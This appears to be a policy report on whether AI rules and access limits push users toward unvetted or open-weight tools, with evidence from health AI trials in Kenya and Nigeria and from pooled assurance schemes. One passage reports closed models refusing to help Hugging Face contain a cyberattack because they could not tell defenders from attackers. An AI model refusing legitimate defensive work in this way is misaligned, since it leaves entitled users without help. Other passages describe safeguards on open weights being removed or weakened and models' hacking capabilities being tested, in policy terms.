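Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere and found that Italians were about 50% less likely to publish a software release in the first two business days of the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose during the ban and then returned to normal, so some people apparently got around the ban and kept using ChatGPT. But Italians had few comparable chatbots to switch to at the time, so we can't infer from this case whether a similar ban today would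 lead people to use open-weight models.

Scientists may be especially good at getting around restrictions. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that researchers used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. Countries with and without bans differ in many other ways, and the bans are unlikely to have caused the extra use.

A stronger test might have come in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators called the order the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

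*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats those 19 days as a natural experiment, comparing programmers who lost Fable 5 with others who had used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, throughout. It follows only people who used Anthropic's coding tool, so a programmer who left for Kimi would disappear from the data. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* both argue that the episode will drive foreign buyers to Chinese models. That is plausible, but neither article measures how many buyers moved.

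Rules can also reduce the supply of open models. In an opinion article, the FII Institute (2026) says the largest open-source provider held back releases in the EU in 2024 and 2025 because it feared regulation. Europeans may have used fewer open models as a result, or turned to Chinese ones.

A good study would follow small and large deployers in a place with a new assurance rule and similar deployers in a place without one. Suppose the share of small clinics using open-weight models rises from 10% to 25% under the rule and from 10% to 22% elsewhere. The rule would account for only about 3 of the 15 points. Without the second group, researchers could easily attribute all 15 points to the rule, even though the average price of open models fell by more than two-thirds in a year. If the rule were also associated with a 3-point rise among large hospitals, compliance costs would be an unlikely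 explanation, because large hospitals can afford them.

Researchers would have to record whether each clinic uses a vetted tool, an online chatbot, an open-weight model, or nothing. They would also need anonymous answers from staff or records of internet traffic, since managers often don't know what staff use. The EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027, so researchers would need to collect baseline figures by then.

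Bans on DeepSeek offer a second chance to measure whether organisations switch to open weights when an app is restricted. Italy banned the app in early 2025, but the weights remained free to download, according to CEPS (2026). Australia barred DeepSeek products from federal government systems that February, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule in July. Surveys before and after the bans could have detected such a switch.

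### What testers check, and what they don't

The company that makes an open-weight model decides how thoroughly to test it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found big differences between companies and no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release. Meta had just published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. After very little testing, one company can openly release a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

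Governments also test some of these models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated several Chinese ones, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested how far Kimi K3 could get in a simulated attack on a company network. The leading American models got to step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 to step 17, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, until then the best open model at hacking, averaged only 11 steps.

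Such tests help a government judge whether a model could assist an attacker. They cover hacking, programming, science and mathematics but do not measure how reliably a model reads a blood test, so a clinic that uses a government-tested model for diagnosis is still using a tool that has not been vetted for that purpose. The programme is also fragile. In an August letter, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had no leader.

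Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards. A well-meaning deployer can also weaken them by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary further training weakened a model's safety behaviour, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. This probably affects few deployers so far, since only 10% of the AI developers in Menlo's survey had trained a model further.

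More often, the deployer runs a different version from the one that others tested. A Chinese hospital with the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek has a much smaller model than the 671-billion-parameter version, though both are called R1. The Japanese hospital ran compressed weights, while the published scores it cites for Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek came from tests run through online services. A hospital can only find out how its own set-up performs by testing it, and that test costs a small clinic nearly as much as a large one.

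European law closes only part of the gap. Gomes points out that, under EU guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Minor changes can still affect safety, though rules on the finished medical product may cover some of them.

### Kimi and Mythos: two ways to limit hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, safer by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Deployers paid nothing for this safeguard and did not have to install or check it. The model still led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*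 (December 2026).

Poor organisations may have the most to gain from this kind of safeguard. The British and American testers judged that Kimi K3, given initial access to a network, could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself. A rural clinic with one part-time IT worker could easily fit that description. But the protection is modest, because K3.1 Pro's 81% was still far above its predecessor's 33%. The safeguard also doesn't prevent medical mistakes, and it makes the model slightly less useful to a clinic that wants help with its own security.

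In April 2026 Anthropic instead gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Everyone else had to wait, including clinics, small software companies and local governments that might have wanted to check their own systems.

Those defenders were supposed to benefit indirectly when the chosen organisations fixed flaws in shared software, but the fixes have been slow. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Even after someone writes a fix, the clinic has to install it.

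The excluded defenders may have missed less than it seems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mostly need to find and fix them, so the restriction may have hindered attackers more than defenders.

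In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The current versions, released in November, keep the division between general and restricted access. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). A rural clinic can now use a very capable model, but probably not the version that would help it most in responding to a cyberattack.

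ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes an attack on Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Leading American closed models refused to process the evidence because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack. This is a documented case of safeguards pushing a user from a closed model to an open one, although the cause was a refusal rather than the price of assurance. Hugging Face is an AI company with experts on staff, and a clinic in the same position might have had no help at all.

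### Whether US reviews should cover open weights

In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a new model, according to Compliance Week. The scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models, after a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks this is a mistake. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the successor from the same testing.

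Opponents reply that testing is pointless if users can undo the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can get round the safeguards on closed models too, and that this is no excuse for leaving them out. Most users never try to remove them.

Opponents of banning open-weight models that fail safety requirements doubt that a ban could work, because copies of the weights spread around the world within minutes and only law-abiding users would obey. CEPS makes a similar point about Europe. MacCarthy thinks a ban would still reach most people, because they get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can control both.

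If MacCarthy is right, a ban would mostly stop ordinary users, and a determined attacker would find a copy elsewhere. A clinic that had built its note-taking around the banned model would lose access to it. The loss would be small if the clinic could switch to another open model that had passed the review. It would be much larger if most developers skipped the review, or if the review took so long that only a few companies applied. The developer would pay for the review, but the clinic would still need its own local evaluation.

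## Whether an unvetted AI tool is worse than no tool

A clinic that loses an AI model to a ban may turn to an unvetted tool or use none. The unvetted tool could easily be better for patients than no tool, though the invented example assumed it was worse. In Kenya and Nigeria, general AI models that local staff had set up and monitored improved health workers' decisions slightly at most, with no clear effect on patients' health. Members of the public who asked chatbots for help on their own did no better than people who mostly searched the web, and did worse on one measure.

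Comparing an unvetted tool with no tool shows whether displacement to unvetted tools hurts patients more than going without. People often confuse this with comparing an unvetted tool with a vetted one, which shows what patients lose when their clinic can't pay for assurance.

Without an AI tool, patients usually still receive care, often from an overworked health worker with nobody to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented are among people who had already reached a health service.

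### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics, mostly in low- and middle-income parts of Nairobi. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then do a supervised internship, see most of the patients. Since 2024 many of them have used AI Consult, a tool that reads an officer's notes and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. It runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, with added instructions about Kenyan guidelines. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit, but Penda tested and monitored it.

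In the 2024 version, officers pressed a button to ask for advice. Penda's own quality team checked 100 of the replies and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of trained physicians then reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged that 115 of the replies (7.8%) contained harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful replies in a random sample of 100 would be less than 1 in 3,000, so the two teams almost certainly applied different standards or looked at different kinds of reply. A clinic that checks its own tool may therefore approve it too easily.

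The officers' own notes were riskier than the tool's advice. The panel found a safety concern in 37% of the notes officers wrote before seeing any advice, and a severe or life-threatening risk in 9%. The tool helped more often than it harmed. Officers used it to remove or reduce a risk in 118 records, and carried its harmful advice into their final notes in 67. But they took up more than half of the harmful advice and dealt with only about a fifth of the risks already in their notes. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

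Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically during every visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave this version to a random half of the officers at each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

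In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped to write it.

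The results from Penda's first month are probably a better guide to what happens when a clinic's staff use a free chatbot without any support. Officers had the tool and some training but no coaching, and many left red warnings unresolved. Diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, but both drops could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, chose colleagues to promote it and showed each officer how often they had left warnings unresolved. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from over a third to a fifth, and the larger benefits appeared.

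### Did patients get better?

The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes. From April to July 2025, 52 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics had the tool, again with GPT-4o, and 51 did not. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

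These raw rates are slightly better for the officers without the tool, but the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and only 401 in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A small benefit is therefore more likely than a small harm, but the tool may have had no effect.

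The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, but not a modest improvement. Detecting a modest difference in rare events such as hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Seventeen patients in the group without the tool and 14 in the group with it died or went to hospital, too few to show whether the tool is safe in rare, serious cases.

Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool more highly. Running the model cost $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower. The tool may also have made a large difference to a few people. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who credits it with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

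We can't treat the Penda trial as a comparison between an unvetted tool and no tool. Penda had adapted AI Consult to its clinics, an independent board monitored the trial's safety, and researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. The officers without AI Consult could use their usual sources of information, so some may have been asking free chatbots. If so, the trial partly compared AI Consult with unvetted AI.

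Penda also had good routines before it used AI. An earlier system of fixed reminders, together with other work to improve quality, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to more than 90% within a year. A worse-run clinic might gain more from AI because it has more mistakes to correct, but its staff might also be worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

### A second opinion in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to the way clinicians consult chatbots informally. At two private clinics in Kano in early 2025, community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model of that period gave instant feedback, and the worker could revise the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the first and final versions of the plan without knowing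 which was which. A software fault spoiled the blinding in the first weeks, so the ratings cover only about 450 patients.

After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients, and they reported that the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. The physicians, however, found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Slightly fewer of the revised plans left out a drug the patient needed, but the workers ordered more tests that the physicians thought useless. The advice led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found one case of each.

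The workers struggled to tell good advice from bad. The model suggested nearly four changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. In one case, the model told a worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before treating the patient, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

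The measured benefit can depend on who judges the plans. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians also rated the plans, using only written notes and test results. By their ratings, the advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. By the ratings of the physicians who had met these patients, the fall was less than 4 points, which could be chance. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks of high blood pressure, or the treating physicians may have known which treatments their patients would follow. Korom and colleagues also used doctors who read only the notes, so their 13% could overstate the improvement that patients would notice.

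Even the Kano study was more careful than typical informal use. The researchers had tested their instructions to the model extensively and told it which tests the clinics could do and how to treat common diseases. A nurse using a free chatbot would probably leave out most of that information. Nobody treated a patient based on the model's advice, so the study has no patient outcomes.

Other researchers have tested models on written questions, which is quicker than running a trial. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared the answers of five models with those of local clinicians. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) made a similar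 comparison in Kenya with models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Some tests are out of date when they appear. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues), published in November 2026, studied ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Good answers to written questions also don't guarantee that people will use a model well.

### People who ask a chatbot themselves

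Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

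When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without an assigned chatbot. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, then nearly half of the other group did. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and most people in both chose wrongly.

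People often left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

For patients, the choice of action matters more than the name of the disease. On that measure, a chatbot was about as good as the free alternatives, so an unvetted tool would do about as much harm as no tool. But this result came from volunteers responding to imaginary illnesses in a country with a free health service. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice rely largely on what participants say they would do. Someone who faces a large bill for seeing a doctor may be much more willing to believe a reassuring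 answer.

OpenAI replied that it had phased out the tested model and newer ones were much better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). That is probably true of their medical knowledge, but the tested models could already name the condition. Better models could still help by prompting users for missing details.

Newer models don't improve equally at everything. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42% of its replies and the newer GPT-5 in 46%. Both recognised all the most urgent cases, and on average they recommended more urgent care than necessary. This is the safer mistake for patients who can easily see a doctor, but those who can't afford one may pay for a needless visit or learn to ignore the warnings.

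Specialised health chatbots also make mistakes. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, on scenarios written by clinicians. It missed some of the most serious emergencies, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. OpenAI objected that people normally answer follow-up questions and give more context, according to Advisory Board (2026). The objection is reasonable, but many of Bean's participants could add details and still left out important ones.

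There are also documented cases of harm. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors could not see his conversation and inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Such cases show that harm is possible, but not how common it is or how many people went to hospital in time because a chatbot advised it.

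### How common unapproved use is

The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* cites West Health and Gallup research in which one in four Americans used chatbots for health information, with younger people more likely to have done so recently. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by the health research group KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

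These headline figures don't show whether poorer people rely on chatbots more. Wanting information before a visit is different from being unable to pay for one. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Harvard's Adam Rodman said the best time to use a chatbot is just before or after seeing a doctor. Someone who can't afford the appointment can't have the doctor check the chatbot's advice. A useful survey would ask people what they did after the chatbot answered and compare the answers by income and insurance.

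The evidence on clinicians is also incomplete. In a 2024 survey that Abaluck and colleagues cite as evidence of informal use, about a fifth of UK general practitioners said they used generative AI in their work. The figure does not separate employer-approved tools from unapproved ones, and UK doctors' use is not a guide to use in poor clinics elsewhere. Managers' reports of unapproved use, like those from the Australian utilities, suggest it is common, but they come from other industries.

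### What this does to the harm rates

None of these studies compares an unvetted tool with both a vetted tool and no tool. The table shows what the main ones compared and who checked the AI's advice before it could affect a patient.

| Setting | Comparison | Who checked the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Penda, 2025 error study | Officers with and without an adapted GPT-4o tool | The officer, with coaching and monitoring |
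| Penda, 2025 randomised trial | The same, but measured by treatment failure | The officer, with safety monitoring |
| Kano, 2025 | A health worker's plan before and after AI advice | The worker, then a physician who treated every patient |
| UK public | Chatbots and people's usual sources | Nobody, but the illnesses were imaginary |

Because of the supervision, the African results probably overstate how well an unvetted tool would do. In the randomised trial, the adjusted odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. If we optimistically assume that unvetted tools do as well, they would cut harm by about a quarter compared with no tool. The table applies this assumption and two more cautious ones to the poor clinics in the invented example, where 30% comply, 40% use an unvetted tool and 30% go without. The old rule left 20 injuries per 10,000 people.

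| Assumption about unvetted tools | Injuries with an unvetted tool | Injuries with no tool | Average under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than nothing, as in the original example | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| Same as nothing | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| 23% less harm than nothing | 23 | 30 | 21.2 |

The evidence is closest to the second and third rows, so displacement may do much less damage than in the original example. But the poor clinics still do worse than under the old rule, because fewer of their patients have the good tool that cuts injuries to 10.

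That figure of 10 now looks too optimistic for this kind of tool. If a well-supported AI assistant only reduces injuries from 30 to 23 per 10,000 patients, losing it adds 7 injuries per 10,000, not 20. Suppose all the poor clinics had such a tool before the rule, and 70% of them then lost it and had nothing as good. The average would rise from 23 to 27.9, an increase of 4.9 rather than 8. The benefit of vetting and the harm from displacement would then both be smaller than either side expects. Retina readers could still be different, because they do one well-defined job and a patient can lose their sight if a case is missed.

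Researchers have measured the gap between vetted and unvetted tools less than any other part of this question. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) provide a rough proxy in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*. HelpMum, the Nigerian organisation where they work, fine-tuned a Llama model on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. Two Nigerian physicians rated its answers 4.9% higher overall than the original model's. However, local training is not the same as vetting, and an average is a poor measure of the rare, dangerous answers that vetting is mainly meant to catch.

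### Woebot and the general chatbots

Therapy chatbots are the closest AI comes to a direct case of displacement. Woebot, which the psychologist Alison Darcy launched in 2017, led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Staff wrote its replies in advance, so it could not make up advice. In a small trial that year, 70 students used either Woebot or an e-book about depression for two weeks. Depression scores fell among the Woebot users but not among the e-book readers. The FDA later gave a version for postnatal depression "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not an approval.

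Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025. Darcy told the health news outlet STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. She also said that AI was moving faster than the regulators, who had not worked out how to handle the newer language models. General chatbots did not face the same obstacle. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by the use its maker intends, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a therapist.

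This fits part of the displacement argument, since a company that sought authorisation left the market while general chatbots stayed. But it is the founder's own account, and competition from free chatbots might have hurt Woebot under any rules. Its users lost a tool with some trial evidence and a predictable set of replies, though not a vetted one in the strict sense, because the app never received FDA authorisation.

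General chatbots can be riskier for people in distress. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old American sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility but has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The psychiatric triage test used single messages, so it could not have detected that weakness. However, some users would otherwise talk to nobody, and a lawsuit can't show whether they are better or worse off on average.

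No published study appears to have tracked how many of Woebot's users turned to general chatbots, found a therapist or stopped looking for help after it closed. About 1.5 million people had used the app in its eight years. Even if all of them had switched to ChatGPT, they would have made up only about 0.2% of the more than 800 million people using it each week by October 2025, so the growth of general chatbots must have had other causes.

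## Whether shared assurance works

In theory, pooling can cut a small clinic's testing costs by about 95%. That saving depends on clinics joining the scheme, the scheme surviving, and its results holding at each site. Medicines regulators have pooled reviews for 25 years with demonstrable results, while attempts to pool health AI testing, which began about three years ago, have been much less successful.

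### One review of a medicine for many countries

A government with a small medicines agency has much the same problem as the rural clinic, because fully reviewing a drug takes as much work for a small country as for a large one. In 2001, the World Health Organization (WHO) began a prequalification programme, reviewing some medicines once on everyone's behalf. *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* describes this as a "surrogate" approval. Buyers such as the Global Fund, which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment, could rely on it while poorer countries built up their own agencies. About a third of the reviewers came from Africa.

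Most countries still want to register a medicine themselves before anyone sells it. Under a second procedure, a national agency can reuse WHO's work. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* sets out the steps:

1. WHO reviews the product's data and inspects the factory.
2. The manufacturer asks to use the procedure and sends the national agency the same file that WHO approved.
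3. The agency gets access to WHO's assessment and inspection reports, so it need not repeat either job.
4. The agency makes its own decision within 90 days, then has 30 more days to tell WHO and the manufacturer.

The 90 days are a commitment, and the period starts only when the agency has the reports. Still, *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* reports 403 quick registrations under the procedure since 2013. The scheme covered 36 countries and the Caribbean Community by 2018, so that is about 11 registrations per country. Two of the paper's authors worked for the Gates Foundation, which supplied the figures. Uganda's register listed 3,130 products in 2012, according to *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda*, so the procedure has reached only a small part of the market.

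The products it did reach seem to be better than average. In 2011, WHO published tests of malaria medicines on sale in six African countries. Overall, 28.5% of the samples failed, but fewer than 4% of the prequalified ones did. Manufacturers who apply are probably already more careful, so the review probably explains only part of the difference.

Prequalification also helped to lower prices by letting low-cost manufacturers compete. A year of standard three-drug HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 in 2000. The Indian company Cipla offered it for $350 in 2001, and the price later fell below $100. Campaigns and patent disputes mattered too, but large donors needed some reason to trust generic drugs before buying them in bulk. The FDA's crackdown on old drugs raised prices, because the first company to win approval could have the market to itself, whereas WHO approves every manufacturer that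 passes.

Manufacturers pay fees for the review, and donors have covered much of the remaining cost. WHO's list reflects the donors' priorities. By June 2009, 241 of the 280 drugs WHO had prequalified were for HIV. A country that mainly needed a heart drug got almost nothing from the shared review.

### Joint reviews in Africa

The East African Community, a regional bloc, also introduced joint factory inspections and joint registration of medicines to reduce each national agency's workload. Separately, under guidelines from 2016, Uganda stopped inspecting foreign factories in countries with well-established regulators and now checks only their documents. However, about 60% of the products on its 2012 register came from India, and only about a fifth came from countries whose regulators or inspection schemes Uganda could easily rely on, so the change saves less work than it seems to.

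Zimbabwe's experience is more encouraging. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* credits WHO prequalification with helping the country quickly approve a vaginal ring and a long-acting injection. Staff from Zimbabwe's agency had taken part in WHO's reviews and inspections, so the shared system also trained the people who relied on it. A clinic that only receives a certificate for an AI tool would not get this training in how to judge the next one.

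The African Union's treaty establishing the African Medicines Agency came into force in 2021. The agency is meant to coordinate joint reviews across the continent, while national agencies keep their powers. The agency appointed its first director general in 2025, so it has had little time to shorten waits for medicines.

WHO's procedure would suit AI tools badly because it works only when every country gets the same product. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* lists what must stay the same before a country can rely on WHO's review of a diagnostic test, including the version, factory, component suppliers, labels and intended use. Even differences in labelling rules can make a product ineligible. Providers update AI tools often, and some hospitals retrain them on their own patients' data, so two sites rarely run the same product for long.

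### Shared laboratories for health AI

In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a US network of laboratories where independent assessors would test health AI against agreed standards. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the laboratories would be a "shared resource" for organisations with unequal means. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, wanted about 30 laboratories, and Biden administration officials promoted the idea.

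Critics objected to who would run it. Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic were prominent in CHAI, and the investment firm a16z, which had its own stake because it invests in their smaller rivals, warned that such companies would control which products reached the market. In May 2024, a Republican congresswoman said the laboratories showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo, meaning that an industry comes to control its regulator.

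At a meeting in October 2024, about 80 CHAI members were still discussing who the customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer organisations would see the results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Anderson was telling reporters at the time that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson now calls it a misstep, because hospitals wanted help monitoring the tools they had already installed. One of the country's richest hospitals told him that overseeing a handful of models cost it millions of dollars a year. CHAI began recommending companies that sell software for managing AI.

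One partnership did resemble a laboratory. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, would let developers test heart failure models on patient data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Mount Sinai was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that the partnership launched without any models to test. Developers would pay for the testing, and a rural clinic would have seen only the results they chose to publish. The clinic would still have had to do its own local evaluation, because the partnership could not check how a model would work at a particular hospital.

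In October 2025, two senior US health officials wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund laboratories that the government could not hold accountable. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI, which had certified two laboratories by then, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. In a narrower effort, the American Heart Association is working with a data company to test models for heart disease.

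CHAI still publishes guidance, including an October 2026 playbook on how organisations should take in new AI tools. In *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (2026), seven evaluators compared CHAI's guide with one from South Korea's government. They gave CHAI's guide 5 out of 5 for public access, but only 2 for how far organisations had put it into practice. The Korean guide, which is backed by legislation, scored 3 for access and 4 for practice. The evaluators scored documents and did not measure whether patients were safer.

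### Certificates for hospitals and testing sites in Europe

The Joint Commission based its voluntary AI certification on its work with CHAI. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, reports that the Commission's leaders designed the scheme to suit both major health systems and small rural clinics. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the Commission assesses how an organisation manages AI and does not certify AI products. A certified clinic should have sound practices for managing AI, but it would still need evidence about each tool it buys.

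Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey hospital network, was the first organisation to earn the certificate. It had been refining its AI governance for years, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*. One early certificate can't show who will eventually take part in a scheme open to more than 22,000 organisations, but those that already have an AI committee will find it easiest to join.

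Since 2023, the EU has helped to pay for four networks of shared testing sites, for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, with a combined budget of about €220 million over five years. The health network, led by the Charité hospital in Berlin, has about 50 partners in nine countries. The AI Act also requires every member country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies develop a system under a regulator's supervision. Small companies get priority and usually pay nothing. Spain, which started first, chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025.

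These schemes mainly serve the companies that build AI. A clinic can benefit by volunteering as a test site, or if a small provider gets a cheap test and passes on the saving. There appears to be no published count of how many small deployers have benefited in either way. Twelve systems in one country are also few compared with the thousands of organisations that will have to comply.

### Advisers for clinics without experts

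Another approach is to share expertise. The Health AI Partnership, a coalition that includes Duke Health and the Mayo Clinic, runs a Practice Network that gives safety-net providers one-to-one help with buying, testing and installing AI. North Country HealthCare, the Arizona provider with unreliable Wi-Fi, was one of the first members. The network was working with five providers in late 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. KFF's *Community Health Center Patients, Financing, and Services* (2026) reports that nearly 1,400 community health centres served 32.7 million patients in 2025.

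According to the Center for Care Innovations, experts at one training programme for safety-net providers said most providers did not need a dedicated AI team. They suggested forming a working group of existing IT, compliance, security and legal staff, who already know how to buy technology. That may suit a provider with 13 clinics, but at a single clinic one person may do all of those jobs.

Some health centres get similar help from their software supplier. OCHIN (2026), a non-profit that provides health IT to community clinics, describes helping an Ohio provider with about 30,000 patients introduce AI that reduces paperwork, though this is OCHIN's own account of its work with a customer.

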